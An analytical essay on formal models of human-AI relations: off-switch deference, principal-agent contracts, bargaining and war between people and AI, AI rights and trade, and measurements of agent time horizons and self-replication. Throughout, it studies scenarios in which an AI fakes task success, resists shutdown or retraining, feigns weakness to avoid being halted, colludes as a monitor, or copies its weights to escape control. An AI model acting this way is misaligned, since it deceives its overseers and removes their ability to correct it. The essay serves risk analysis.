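In the off-switch game, the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption because a powerful AI might have far more information than its supervisors. In the paper's main example, a human wants an AI assistant to delete some files. Only the human knows which version of the operating system is running, and only the assistant knows whether the code it has is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

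| Operating system | Running legacy code | Running modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks first, the human should refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0. The average payoff is then (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. They do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. The human gives the same answers as before, and the average payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4. So under the best policy for both of them, the assistant acts without asking half the time, even though they want the same thing and the human makes no mistakes.

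If the assistant could tell the human which kind of code it has, it could always defer, and the average would be 2. In general, Garber and colleagues show that an AI can always defer without loss if the human knows everything it knows, and never needs to defer if it knows everything the human knows. The same holds if one side can tell the other everything it has observed.

Between these extremes, giving people more information can make the AI defer less. A second version of the game has three operating systems, 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0. If the human sees only the first digit, the assistant's best policy is to always ask, and the average payoff is 1. If the human sees the full number, the assistant's best policy is to run one of its two kinds of code without asking, and the average payoff rises to 4/3. Letting the assistant send a limited message can also reduce how often it defers, in some games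 from always to almost never. The people in these games are better off even though the assistant defers less, so frequent deference isn't a reliable sign that an arrangement is good for them.

These gains require the human to understand the AI's policy. If people ignore what they could infer from the AI's choice to ask, extra information can leave both sides worse off, and the AI may then have a reason to keep them less informed. The model also assumes a single round of play and no penalty for asking. Freedman and Gleave showed that the original game's main results require human feedback to carry no penalty. In our first example, a robot that is 99% sure would stop deferring even to an infallible human if asking reduced the payoff by more than 0.1.

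### Limiting what a possibly hostile AI can do

All these robots try to help, but Fudenberg and Liang (2025), in *Friend or Foe*, consider a designer who doesn't know whether an AI wants to help or to do as much harm as possible. The AI knows everything relevant in either case, so the designer can't limit its knowledge, only how much her decisions depend on what it tells her.

Suppose 40% of patients need a risky treatment. Treating a patient who needs it is worth 1, and treating one who doesn't is worth −1. Without advice, the designer treats nobody and gets 0. She then gives the AI an attribute that splits the patients into groups of 40% and 60%, and asks how it relates to the need for treatment. At best, the smaller group contains exactly the patients who need treatment, and she gains 0.4 per patient in the population by following an honest AI's report. A hostile AI could instead report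 that two-thirds of the larger group need treatment and nobody else does. This matches the 40% she already knows, so she can't detect the lie. She treats the whole larger group, none of whom need it, and loses 0.6.

If she considers only these two extremes, she should use the AI only if she is more than 60% sure that it is honest. An attribute that separates out just 10% of patients is safer. The AI could help or hurt her by at most 0.1, because it can't persuade her to treat the other 90% without claiming that at least 45% of all patients need treatment. She would then only need to be more than 50% sure that it is honest. Fudenberg and Liang show more generally that attributes that pick out rare groups are an efficient way to limit the damage, although they also limit the benefit.

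Chen and colleagues take a different approach and propose testing an AI without telling it whether a task is real. With enough tests, this catches misaligned AIs or deters them from misbehaving, but only under the further capability assumption that they have imperfect recall.

*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) reaches a compatible conclusion for partly misaligned AI. Delegating every kind of decision requires nearly perfect alignment, but delegating particular kinds can be rational even with moderate misalignment if the AI is sufficiently more accurate than people or can do enough that they can't.

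### Paying for effort that nobody sees

Economists usually study agents whose interests only partly conflict with those of the people they work for. In a principal-agent problem, a principal delegates a task to an agent who knows more about it. *Moral hazard* arises when the principal can't see what the agent does, and *adverse selection* when she can't see what kind of agent she has. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) argue in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* that both problems arise when a person or a language model delegates tasks to other language models. The principal doesn't see everything in the other models' context windows, can't read their aims from their weights, and often sees only part of their reasoning.

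Suppose the agent can work or shirk. Working costs it 2 and raises the chance of success from 0.5 to 0.9. The principal sees only whether the task succeeds, and can't make the agent pay her. If she offers a bonus w for success, the agent works if

0.9w − 2 ≥ 0.5w,

which requires w to be at least 5. The agent then gets 0.9 × 5 − 2 = 2.5 more than it needs to make the job worthwhile. This surplus is its *agency rent*. If the principal could see effort, she would pay 2 for it and leave no rent.

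She also loses something that the agent doesn't gain. If she could see effort, she would pay for it whenever success was worth more than 5 to her. With the bonus, she pays for it only when success is worth more than 11.25, and otherwise lets the agent shirk.

Competition among agents can remove the rent only if they can pay for the job in advance. In the discussion of a review of this literature, Wei Dai asked why agents wouldn't underbid one another until no rent was left. In our example, an agent that offers to take the job for a bonus of 4 would get 1.6 by working and 2 by shirking, so it would shirk, and the principal should turn it down.

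A more capable agent may earn a larger or smaller rent. If it can do the work at half the cost, a bonus of 2.5 is enough and the rent falls to 1.25. If it instead succeeds 80% of the time without effort, a principal who still wants it to make an effort must offer a bonus of 20, and the rent rises to 16.

### An option the principal never thought of

Now suppose the agent can also fake success. Faking costs it 0.5 and always convinces the principal, who has never thought of this possibility. Under her contract, the agent's choices have the following payoffs.

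| What the agent does | Expected bonus | Cost | Agent's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shirk | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Work | 4.5 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Fake success | 5 | 0.5 | 4.5 |

The agent fakes success. If real success is worth 20 to the principal, she expects 0.9 × (20 − 5) = 13.5 from the contract, but she gets −5. Without a bonus, the agent would have had no reason to work or to fake, and she would have got 10.

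A larger bonus makes the problem worse, because faking brings in the bonus more reliably than work does and takes less effort. The principal can solve this by inspecting apparent successes. If she inspects 40% of them, detects every fake among those and refuses to pay for it, faking is worth only 0.6 × 5 − 0.5 = 2.5, no more than working. Inspection might take little effort, but she won't do it if the possibility of faking never occurs to her.

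Such unawareness differs from ordinary uncertainty. A principal who thought there was a 1% chance that faking was possible could work out whether to inspect. The unaware principal can't assign it a probability because she hasn't thought of it. An agent that can find strategies beyond human imagination would often leave people unaware in this way.

### Hanson and Christiano on agency failure

Economists have studied agency problems for decades, so we might be able to use their work to judge how dangerous it is to delegate to AI. A dispute over whether we can began with a scenario by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. In the first part of the scenario, machine learning makes society much better at pursuing goals that are easy to measure. Companies chase profits by manipulating customers, police forces reduce complaints instead of crime, and people gradually lose the ability to change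 course. In the second part, systems that seek influence come to dominate, and eventually many of them fail at the same time.

The economist Robin Hanson read this as a prediction about agency rents. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, he argued that rents and losses should grow roughly in line with the benefits as agents become more capable. He took Christiano to fear that they will grow so much faster that people end up far worse off, and he knew of nothing in the large literature on agency that supports this. Economists' models typically assume perfectly rational agents, "and thus infinitely smart agents", and still find only modest rents. Hanson imagined a twelve-year-old monarch choosing people to run the kingdom, and doubted that the child would do worse with more capable candidates.

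A commenter asked for models with a very limited principal and a fully rational agent. Hanson answered that such models exist and don't show huge additional rents. Asked which ones, Hanson provided literature searches and three papers. The commenter replied that in these papers either the agent was the limited one or both sides were equally limited.

Carlier and Davidson (2020), in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, searched for models in which the principal is less rational than the agent. They also consulted several contract theorists, but found only two such papers. Economists usually have reason to study the opposite case, such as a company that exploits its customers' mistakes. A reader complained that the review doesn't describe its search, which matters for a negative result. However, Hanson's position needs examples, and he didn't supply any.

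Carlier and Davidson also asked Christiano whether his scenario requires unusually large rents, and he said it doesn't. Ordinary rents make AI systems richer, and people can become richer too while their share of influence shrinks. People lose in absolute terms only if a conflict follows.

This is possible even when people get most of the income. If success is worth 20 and faking is impossible, each task in our example brings the principal 13.5 and the agent 2.5. If people save a tenth of their income and AI systems save all of theirs, the savings per task are 1.35 for people and 2.5 for AI systems. This assumes that the AI systems keep what they earn, but Hanson pointed out that most of it might go to their owners, as most of what slaves produced went to slaveholders. In any case, a theory of rents doesn't predict what agents will do with their wealth, so on this reading Hanson's objection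 doesn't address Christiano's main worry.

In the scenario associated with Bostrom, a machine pursues its assigned goal in a disastrous way that nobody foresaw. In agency theory terms, the principal is unaware that the agent has a catastrophic option. Nearly all standard models give the principal a full list of the agent's options, so they exclude this failure by assumption.

The economist Daniel Garrett gave Carlier and Davidson the example of a system rewarded for reducing carbon dioxide. If the principal knows of only one method, her contract may reward another that indirectly kills everyone. Garrett suggested that economists may give such cases little attention because the conclusion follows so directly.

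Carlier and Davidson conclude that models of unawareness can't resolve the dispute, because the results depend entirely on which options the modeler assumes the principal has missed. Hanson replied in the discussion that the theory of supply and demand is also simple but still useful. He added that real employers overlook things too, so anyone who thinks AI will be very different should build a model that shows it. I think he is right that simple models can be useful. The faking example is simple, and it shows that an inspection rate of 40% would be enough. But the modest rents in standard models are no reassurance about options that those models leave out.

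The review also notes that these models usually assume courts can enforce contracts. It argues that if contracts with AI proved unenforceable, people would soon notice and stop using AI. A commenter objected that this assumes the early failures are small enough to learn from. An agent that waits for better odds before it stops cooperating with people would not produce any early failures. Laws and loyal soldiers protect the young monarch and limit what even a brilliant regent can do. Carlier and Davidson suggest studying rulers whose own guards killed them.

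### Contracts with an unaware principal

Since the review, economists have published more models in which the agent is aware of more than the principal. Francetich and Schipper (2025), in *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness*, study a buyer who doesn't know a contractor's costs and is unaware of some of the values they could take. Before she offers terms, the contractor can tell her about costs she has overlooked. If she has overlooked only high costs, contractors who have those costs will tell her about them, but if she has overlooked only low costs, no contractor will.

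Suppose a buyer values a job at 20 and thinks it costs every contractor 10, so she offers 10. A contractor whose cost is 14 would refuse, so he explains that some contractors have higher costs. If she then considers costs of 10 and 14 equally likely, she does better to offer 14 and gain 6 for certain than to offer 10 and gain 10 half the time. A contractor whose cost is 4 already makes 6 from the original offer. If he told her that such low costs exist, she might offer less, so he keeps quiet.

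A machine that can do a task more easily than anyone imagines is like the contractor whose cost is 4. It has reason to tell people about overlooked difficulties but not about overlooked abilities. Normally, a buyer who knows that a seller could prove something can suspect the worst when the seller stays silent. Francetich and Schipper cite earlier work showing that this reasoning fails when the buyer doesn't know there is anything to prove. They also describe a model by Lei and Zhao in which principals who are unaware of more contingencies delegate a larger set of projects.

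Other models include ways to elicit what the better-informed side knows. In Pram and Schipper's *Efficient Mechanisms under Unawareness* (2025), a mediator collects reports from several agents, tells all of them about every possibility that anyone has mentioned, and lets them revise their reports. The mediator repeats this until nobody has anything to add. With suitable payments, the outcome is efficient given everything the agents are together aware of. But the mediator can't pass on a possibility that none of them reveals.

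A principal may also suspect that she has missed something without knowing what it is. Carlier and Davidson mention this as perhaps the more realistic case. In the bonus example, the principal gets 13.5 if she offers the bonus and the agent works, and 10 if she offers no bonus. If an unknown trick would leave her with −5, the bonus is worth offering as long as she thinks the chance of such a trick is below 19%. If it would leave her with −1,000, the chance has to be below 0.35%. But if most of that loss falls on other people and she is left with −5 herself, she will still accept a risk of up to 19%.

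## Bargaining and conflict between unequal parties

A principal who overlooks a trick can still ask a court to enforce the contract she wrote. An AI strong enough to fight people might not be subject to any court, and people might be unable to make binding promises to it. But fighting destroys things that both sides want, so there should be some settlement that both prefer to a fight. Saklakov's game did not allow a settlement, because each side could only choose between two fixed moves.

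James Fearon (1995) used political science's bargaining model of war to explain why states fight when they could settle. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (Goldstein, 2025) applies this model to people and AI systems with broadly human abilities.

Two sides have to divide a pot of resources worth 1. If they fight, the winner takes the whole pot, but the war destroys a fraction d of it. Let s be the AI's chance of winning (Goldstein's letter is p). On average, war brings the AI s(1 − d) and the humans (1 − s)(1 − d). These add up to 1 − d, so a peaceful split has an extra d to share out. With s = 0.5 and d = 0.2, each side expects 0.4 from war, and both do better with any split that gives the AI between 0.4 and 0.6. (Goldstein gives the range as s(1 − d) to (1 − s)(1 − d), which must be a slip, since here it would contain only the value 0.4.)

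If s falls to 0.3, the AI gets worse terms, but both sides still prefer peace as long as it gets between 0.24 and 0.44. Unequal strength therefore doesn't explain why rational parties fight. Fearon's explanation is that they may have private information and a reason to misrepresent it, or may be unable to commit to the deal.

### Private information

Suppose the AI is either strong, with s = 0.7, or weak, with s = 0.4, and only the AI knows which. With d = 0.2, a strong AI will not settle for less than 0.56, and a weak one for less than 0.32. The humans make a single offer. If they offer 0.56, either kind of AI accepts and the humans keep 0.44. If they offer 0.32, a weak AI accepts and the humans keep 0.68, but a strong AI fights and leaves them with 0.24 on average. The low offer is better for the humans if they put the probability of a strong AI below about 55%. At 50%, for example, they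 would make the low offer even though they know it has an even chance of leading to war.

A strong AI can't prevent this by announcing its strength, because a weak AI would gain 0.24 by making the same announcement if the humans believed it.

War also follows if the AI's estimate of its own chance of winning exceeds the humans' estimate of that chance by more than d/(1 − d), which is 0.25 here, because no split then satisfies both sides. Goldstein expects such disagreements to be unusually likely. A score on a multiple-choice benchmark doesn't translate into a chance of military victory, there is no record of earlier wars between people and machines, and biological weapons may not damage a data centre. People may also be overconfident. Those who think AI systems can never be more than docile servants will put the AI's chance at zero and demand at least 0.8 of the pot, so no deal exists once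 the AI thinks its chance of winning is above 25%.

Goldstein acknowledges that an outcome can be hard to predict without the two sides disagreeing about it, but argues that people and AI systems may analyse the same evidence differently. This is a good reason to expect some disagreement, though we can't tell from this whether it would exceed 0.25.

### Promises that cannot bind

War can also break out when both sides have complete information. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) traces three kinds of conflict to large, rapid shifts in power: preventive wars, attacks that exploit the advantage of striking first, and disputes over things that affect future bargaining power.

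Suppose humans and an AI divide a pot worth 1 in each of ten rounds. The AI's chance of winning a war is 0.3 in the first round and 0.9 from then on. The winner of a war gets all the remaining pots, but the war destroys a fifth of each. If the humans attack at once, they expect 10 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 5.6. If they wait, they get at most 1 in the first round. After that, the AI would rather fight than accept less than 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 per round, which leaves the humans at most 0.28 in each of the other nine rounds. Their total is at most 3.52, so they attack in the first round.

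Both sides would prefer a lasting agreement that gave the humans 60% of every pot. The humans would get 6 instead of 5.6, and the AI would get 4 instead of 2.4. But once the AI's chance of winning had risen to 0.9, it would do better to fight than to keep accepting 40% of each pot. The humans can foresee this, so they have no reason to trust the AI's promise to keep the agreement.

If the AI's chance rose only to 0.5, the humans could get up to 6.4 by keeping the peace, so they would have no need to attack. The argument therefore depends on a capability assumption about how far and how fast the AI's power will grow. Goldstein gives three reasons to expect large shifts: AI systems improve predictably with more data and computing power, some of their abilities have appeared suddenly, and they may increasingly be able to improve themselves.

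Some of the most obvious things to bargain over would shift power between the parties. An AI that accepts an off switch is weaker in every later dispute, as are people who let an AI improve itself. Goldstein compares this to a dispute over high ground, where whoever gets the territory can use it to win the next dispute.

Goldstein also expects people and AI systems to have trouble limiting a war once it starts. In his example, each side gets 0.4 if both hold back and 0.1 if both wage total war. If only one side holds back, it gets 0 and the other gets 0.3. A side then benefits from holding back only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same. Human enemies often limit wars by observing conspicuous limits that both recognise, such as a coastline or the rule against gas. AI systems may have no civilians or cities for humans to spare in return, and their data centres may be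 inside human cities. Goldstein suggests, among other things, giving AI systems a territory of their own, such as Antarctica, so that there is a border to respect.

Goldstein excludes AI systems that are far stronger than people because they would have no need to bargain with us, just as people have no need to bargain with ants. A reader of the LessWrong version of *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* remarked that working out how ants might negotiate with humans is only a small part of the ants' survival problem. The formulas still work for such an AI, but with s = 0.99 and d = 0.01, peace is possible only if the humans accept less than 2% of the pot.

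### Trade as a reason to keep the peace

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, propose to prevent war between humans and AIs by making peace more valuable. Under present law, an AI is its developer's property. If the AI shares only some of the developer's goals, the developer will want to shut it down or retrain it, and the AI will want to prevent this. Salib and Goldstein argue that this puts the two sides in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual peace to mutual attack. The following payoffs, with the humans' listed first, fit that description.

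| | AI leaves humans alone | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Humans leave the AI alone | 5, 5 | 0, 7 |
| Humans attack | 7, 0 | 2, 2 |

The two sides can't escape conflict by signing a peace treaty, because a serious breach would leave no one able to sue. Giving the AI a legal right not to be shut down doesn't help much either, because the AI gains roughly what people lose, and people can't credibly promise to respect that right as AI systems grow more capable.

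Salib and Goldstein would instead give AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations can. Ordinary courts can enforce a contract to swap computing time for a medical discovery. Each exchange benefits both sides, and the gains accumulate only while both survive and keep trading. An AI with property also has something to lose, so the law can deter it with fines.

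Suppose trade adds g to each side's payoff when both leave the other alone. Mutual peace becomes an equilibrium once 5 + g exceeds 7. Mutual attack remains an equilibrium too, so each side still needs some trust in the other. A side does better by keeping the peace if it thinks the probability that the other will do so is above 2/g. This threshold is 40% for g = 5 but only 4% for g = 50. If the long-run gains from trade are as enormous as Salib and Goldstein expect, each side needs only a little trust to make peace the better choice.

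The gains have to be large for the AI as well as for people, which requires a capability assumption that Salib and Goldstein state explicitly. They focus on moderately powerful systems, which have some chance of escaping human control but would run a real risk by fighting. They set aside systems so powerful that they might need nothing from people and face no danger in attacking them. They add that even a superintelligent AI may not belong in that group, because human work could remain worth buying long after machines do everything better.

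### Peace on worse terms than before

A party can avoid war and still do badly. In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni (2026) responds to the hope that people and AI systems will stay on good terms, regardless of what the AI cares about, because they need each other. Mohseni compares a peaceful bargain with the world before AI.

People and the AI divide one unit of resources, with a share y going to people and 1 − y to the AI. (The paper's x, x_h, s and γ are written y, x, m and λ here.) The AI's capability κ is the amount of what it wants, say thousands of paperclips, that it can produce from all the resources. Its output is κ(1 − y) as long as people get a big enough share to sustain their labour, institutions and infrastructure. If they get less, output falls to θκ(1 − y).

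The fraction θ is the AI's independence from humans, measured as the share of its output it could still produce without them. If θ = 0.7, the AI could produce 70% of its output alone, and human cooperation adds the other 30%. θ can differ widely from the share of tasks that the AI does. If people do only 2% of the work but that includes running the only factory that makes the AI's chips, θ could be close to zero. If people do half the work but robots are ready to replace them with little loss of output, θ is close to 1. Breakdown risk is a separate quantity, which concerns how long the AI would keep running after cooperation ended.

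The payoff to people is 1 − e^(−my), where y is the share of resources they hold and m is how many times more productive AI has made resources in human hands. Before AI, people had all the resources and m was 1, so their payoff was 1 − e^(−1) ≈ 0.632. The share x that gives them the same payoff again is 1/m, so if AI makes resources five times as productive, people are as well off as before with a fifth of the resources.

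The disagreement point, which is what each side gets if bargaining fails, can be much worse for people than life before AI. If their payoff before AI was 0.632, they get (1 − δ) × 0.632 when bargaining fails, where δ is the fraction they lose in the conflict or in competition for land and energy. If δ = 0.5, they get 0.316, so they will accept any share above 7.6%, although they need 20% to be as well off as before. A peaceful, efficient deal that both sides accept can therefore still leave people worse off than if they had never built the AI.

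### When exchange is enough

Suppose the AI doesn't care about people at all. It gains from cooperating only if

κ(1 − y) > κθ, which means y < 1 − θ.

People are better off than before only if y is above x. A share that benefits both sides therefore exists only if

θ < 1 − x.

This condition is also sufficient if the share that sustains human labour is below 1 − θ. With x = 0.2, exchange can leave people better off only while θ is below 0.8. At θ = 0.7, the AI can give people 25% of the resources and still produce more than it would alone. At θ = 0.85, giving them more than 15% would leave it worse off than working alone.

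Capability does not affect this condition because κ cancels from both sides. In the first case, an AI with κ = 10 compares 7.5 with 7, and one with κ = 1,000 compares 750 with 700. An AI that is a thousand times better at making paperclips also makes a thousand times more with human help, so it can still give people the same share as before.

Mohseni predicts that exchange will fail as capability grows because he assumes that independence grows with it. He gives reasons for this assumption, such as AI that can do all human work and robots that could run the whole supply chain for computing, but he does not derive it, and he allows that dependence might never end if new tasks for people keep appearing. Capability (κ) and independence (θ) can vary separately. A brilliant theorem prover that runs on chips from human factories has a high κ and a low θ, while a colony of simple robots that can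 mine and refine materials and repair themselves has a low κ and a high θ. Anyone who argues that an AI will be indifferent to human cooperation because it is highly capable therefore has to show how it replaces what people supply.

Even if a good deal is possible, people may not get it. Mohseni uses a version of the economist John Nash's bargaining solution, in which the two sides choose the share that maximises

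(humans' gain)^(1 − p) × (AI's gain)^p.

Each side measures its gain from its disagreement point. The AI's bargaining power, p, represents advantages such as patience and speed. Suppose θ = 0.5, m = 5 and δ = 0.5, and people need 5% of the resources to keep working. Exchange could easily leave people better off, but whether it does depends on p.

| AI's bargaining power p | Human share | Human payoff (0.632 before AI) |
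|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 24% | 0.70 |
| 0.85 | 13% | 0.48 |
| Close to 1 | 7.6% | 0.32 |

Mohseni also solved the model for 16,384 combinations of parameters. The condition for exchange to work held in 62.3% of them, but the bargain left both sides better off without any alignment in only 36.8%. As he notes, these percentages depend on the parameter ranges he chose and aren't probabilities.

### Costs that people can impose

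People can also have leverage because they can do damage. Let λ be the fraction of the AI's full output that it would lose in a conflict. Its disagreement payoff falls to κ(θ − λ), so it will accept a larger human share. An AI that doesn't care about people leaves them better off only if

x < 1 − θ + λ.

For a fully independent AI and x = 0.2, people have to be able to destroy more than a fifth of its output. Capability matters because λ is the fraction of output they can destroy. If people can destroy 3 units of output, λ is 0.3 for an AI with κ = 10 and 0.03 for one with κ = 100. Their leverage lasts only if the damage they can do keeps pace with what the AI can produce. Mohseni doesn't count a relationship that rests on this threat alone as mutually beneficial, since the AI would be better off without people.

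### How much the AI would have to care

Once the AI is fully independent and people can't hurt it, only its concern for them can keep them as well off as before. Mohseni measures this by α, the AI's alignment. The AI gives a weight of α to the human payoff and 1 − α to its own goal. Leaving people the share x costs the AI κx of its output and brings them 0.632, so the AI prefers this to leaving them nothing only if

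α × 0.632 > (1 − α) × κx.

Rearranging this gives a lower bound on the alignment required:

α > κx / (κx + 0.632).

A larger share doesn't relax the bound, because each further unit of resources benefits people less. If the AI also has all the bargaining power, the requirement is stricter, because the AI chooses the share it likes best and must still want to give people more when they reach x. The table shows both requirements for x = 0.2.

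| Capability κ | Lower bound on α | Required α if the AI has all the bargaining power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| 100 | 0.97 | 0.98 |

These values depend on the units used to measure the two payoffs. If we count paperclips in boxes of ten, κ = 10 becomes κ = 1 and the bound falls from 0.76 to 0.24, although the AI hasn't changed. Mohseni therefore relies only on the claim that the required alignment approaches 1 as capability grows, which is true in any fixed units. The AI's effective alignment is also lower if it cares about something that only approximates human welfare. If only half of that approximation tracks the human payoff and the rest is fixed, an α of 0.9 has the same effect as an α of 0.82 on the human payoff itself.

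Concern for people also has to survive competition among AI systems. Suppose aligned systems give people 20% of their resources, misaligned ones give nothing, and each kind multiplies in proportion to what it keeps. If monitors catch half of the misaligned systems and take 30% of their resources, the expected penalty is 15%, which is less than aligned systems give up, so misaligned systems spread. If the monitors take 50%, the expected penalty is 25%, and misaligned systems die out. But if the monitors come from the AI population and the misaligned ones don't report anyone, the 50% penalty is enough only while misaligned systems make up less than a fifth of the population.

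### Halting before the terms change

People who expect worse terms later may want to stop AI development while they still can. Mohseni models this with two periods. After the first, people can halt the transition to a more capable and independent AI and keep the present deal, and they do so if the next deal would give them less. As in Powell's explanation of war, this may leave both sides worse off than a binding promise of a decent share later would have.

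In one of Mohseni's examples, capability rises from 2 to 100 between the periods, and he varies how independent the AI becomes and how much bargaining power it gains. Wasteful halts occur in 65% of these cases when the AI doesn't care about people, and in 86% when its concern for them, α, is 0.8. An AI with this much concern already gives people all the resources in the first period, so people have more to lose by continuing. The halts disappear only when α rises above about 0.995. Moderate alignment can thus make people less willing to continue, at least in this example.

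Mohseni recommends setting up binding commitments while people still have leverage, because a later agreement would reflect the AI's greater power. These commitments would have to bind an AI that may eventually outthink whoever enforces them. People would also need to know when to halt an AI. Mohseni shows that, under certain conditions, if people would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, then capable AI systems have reason to appear weaker, whether or not they are aligned.

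### Comparative advantage

Salib and Goldstein's hope for lasting trade relies on comparative advantage, as does an argument that Mohseni attributes to the economics writer Noah Smith. Suppose that in an hour an AI can solve 100 problems or clean 50 rooms, while a person can solve one problem or clean five rooms. The AI is better at both, but it gives up two solved problems for each room it cleans, while a person gives up only a fifth of one. The AI therefore gains by trading anything less than two solved problems for each room a person cleans.

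Mohseni replies that this shows only that people add something to the AI's output, so θ is below 1. To be as well off as before, they have to add more than the share they need. If they add 3% and need 20%, the AI gains by hiring them at up to 3% but not at 20%. Feeding and housing people also uses land and energy that could run more machines. Smith himself accepts that if energy can be turned into computing, it could be profitable to let people starve and use the energy to make more AI.

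If several groups of people can supply what the AI needs, the AI can make them compete until each gets only its disagreement payoff. In one of Mohseni's examples, 5% of people control an input that the AI depends on, such as computing. They stay better off than before until θ exceeds 0.92, even if the AI doesn't care about anyone. The other 95% have less bargaining power and more to lose in a conflict, and they need an α of 0.81 when θ is only 0.5. An AI's dependence on humans may therefore protect only a few of them.

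This is compatible with Salib and Goldstein's claim that trade could last longer than many people expect, but it means their proposal works only while θ is low enough or people can still do the AI enough damage. Mohseni says much the same about law in general. Once people have lost their leverage, something else has to make the AI follow the law. If that is another AI, its concern for people matters, and if it is a constraint inside the AI itself, that constraint is a form of alignment.

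### Goals that can be satisfied

The claim that alignment must become nearly perfect depends on what Mohseni calls the premise of insatiable goals. Under this premise, as the AI grows more capable, the value it places on an extra unit of resources keeps rising relative to the value people place on that unit. An AI that wants a million paperclips and no more doesn't fit this premise.

Growth could also greatly reduce the resources needed to support people. If AI raises the productivity of human-held resources as fast as its own capability grows, then m = κ and x = 1/κ, so κx is always 1. The lower bound on α then stays at 0.61 however capable the AI becomes, and an AI with all the bargaining power needs an α of 0.73.

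Mohseni accepts this arithmetic but doubts its premise. People need land, food and energy, and technology can reduce the amounts only so far, while an open-ended goal can use whatever the AI gets. He adds that even if keeping people alive took few resources, that wouldn't give an indifferent AI a reason to do it. This reply supports the claim that some alignment is necessary better than the claim that alignment must be nearly perfect. When he solved the model again with goals whose value doesn't grow with capability, no combination of parameters required an α of 0.9 or more. When independence, bargaining power and the harm to humans from conflict were all high, the median required α fell from 0.984 to 0.511.

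### An AI that leaves people alone

Mohseni also discusses Matthew Barnett's argument that an AI has less reason to harm people once it no longer needs them. If the AI can get everything it wants elsewhere, people lose nothing when bargaining fails (δ = 0), so they keep the 0.632 they had before AI.

Mohseni agrees, and so separates two claims. The first is that an AI that neither needs people nor cares about them won't sustain a mutually beneficial relationship, whatever δ is. The second is that people end up worse off than before only if δ is above zero. An AI could make them worse off without a war, by outbidding them for land, energy and materials. Mohseni expects this from an AI with insatiable goals, for much the same reason that the paperclip maker in the forest example came back for the firewood after mining the asteroid. But if the AI would have to spend more to get people's resources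 than they are worth to it, Barnett's conclusion can hold even for such an AI.

An AI with modest goals might leave people's food and land alone but still refuse to let them correct it. Mohseni shows that if people value control over the AI so highly that no gain in consumption could make up for losing all of it, an AI with all the bargaining power must care about them to some degree for them to be better off. The more likely they are to use their control to change what the AI does, the more it must care. This requirement doesn't depend on how capable the AI is or on whether its goal is insatiable.

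## What measurements say about the models' parameters

Mohseni's condition specifies how independent an AI can become before trade alone stops protecting people. Applying it requires estimates of how independent real AI systems are, the chance s that a break with humans succeeds, and the breakdown risk b afterwards. The worked examples used invented values for all three. Researchers have measured some related quantities in existing systems, mostly language models that can use software tools, and they know much more about some of these parameters than about others.

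### The length of task an agent can finish

A break with humans would probably be a long project, so it matters how long a project an agent can finish unaided. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, measures this as a time horizon and publishes the results in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The method has four steps:

1. METR collects more than a hundred tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most of them, it pays skilled professionals to attempt the task and takes the average time of those who succeed as the task's length.
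2. An AI agent attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a curve that gives the agent's probability of success at each task length.
4. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The hours measure how long the tasks take humans, and an agent usually takes a fraction of that time on the tasks it completes. The newest entry on METR's list, from May 2026, is an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours. METR warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so the true value could be much higher.

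The time horizon gives some information about s, but a 50% chance of success is often not enough. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, the curve uses the logarithm of task length, so each doubling of length divides the odds of success by the same factor. Suppose an agent succeeds 50% of the time on 16-hour tasks and 80% of the time on 4-hour tasks. Its odds then halve with each doubling, and it reaches 99% only on tasks of about ten minutes. In the earlier example, an agent that people seldom switch off needed a 92% chance of success before it would break with them. This agent has that chance only on tasks of up to about an hour and twenty minutes. METR reports horizons at 50% and 80% but not at 99%, which would require many more tasks, including very short ones.

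Repeated attempts may not help much either. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third, never succeeded on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, an agent given three attempts per task would be expected to succeed at least once on 87.5% of tasks. An agent with GPT-5's pattern could not succeed on more than about two-thirds, however many attempts it made.

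METR's tasks are also tidier than most real work, because they are self-contained and a program can score the results. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when graders judge the whole result than when an automatic check scores it. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude, so we can't infer from a 16-hour horizon in software how well an agent would run a chip factory. And as the Go studies showed, an agent's good record on ordinary problems can overstate its chance of success against people looking for its weak points.

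### Copying itself and staying online

To survive outside its owners' control, a language model would have to obtain a copy of its own weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), find computers to run on, install itself there and keep its access. The UK's AI Security Institute tests simplified versions of these skills with RepliBench, a set of 20 evaluations it published in 2025. According to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of these evaluations, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

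That is fast progress on average, but the best models were uneven. They did well at the early stages, such as obtaining money and computing power, but struggled to install themselves and keep their access. A real attempt would have to succeed at every stage in sequence without anyone noticing. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time at each of the first three stages and 10% of the time at the fourth has an average success rate of 70%, but only about a 7% chance of completing all four. The Institute considered the models it tested, all released by October 2025, unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions.

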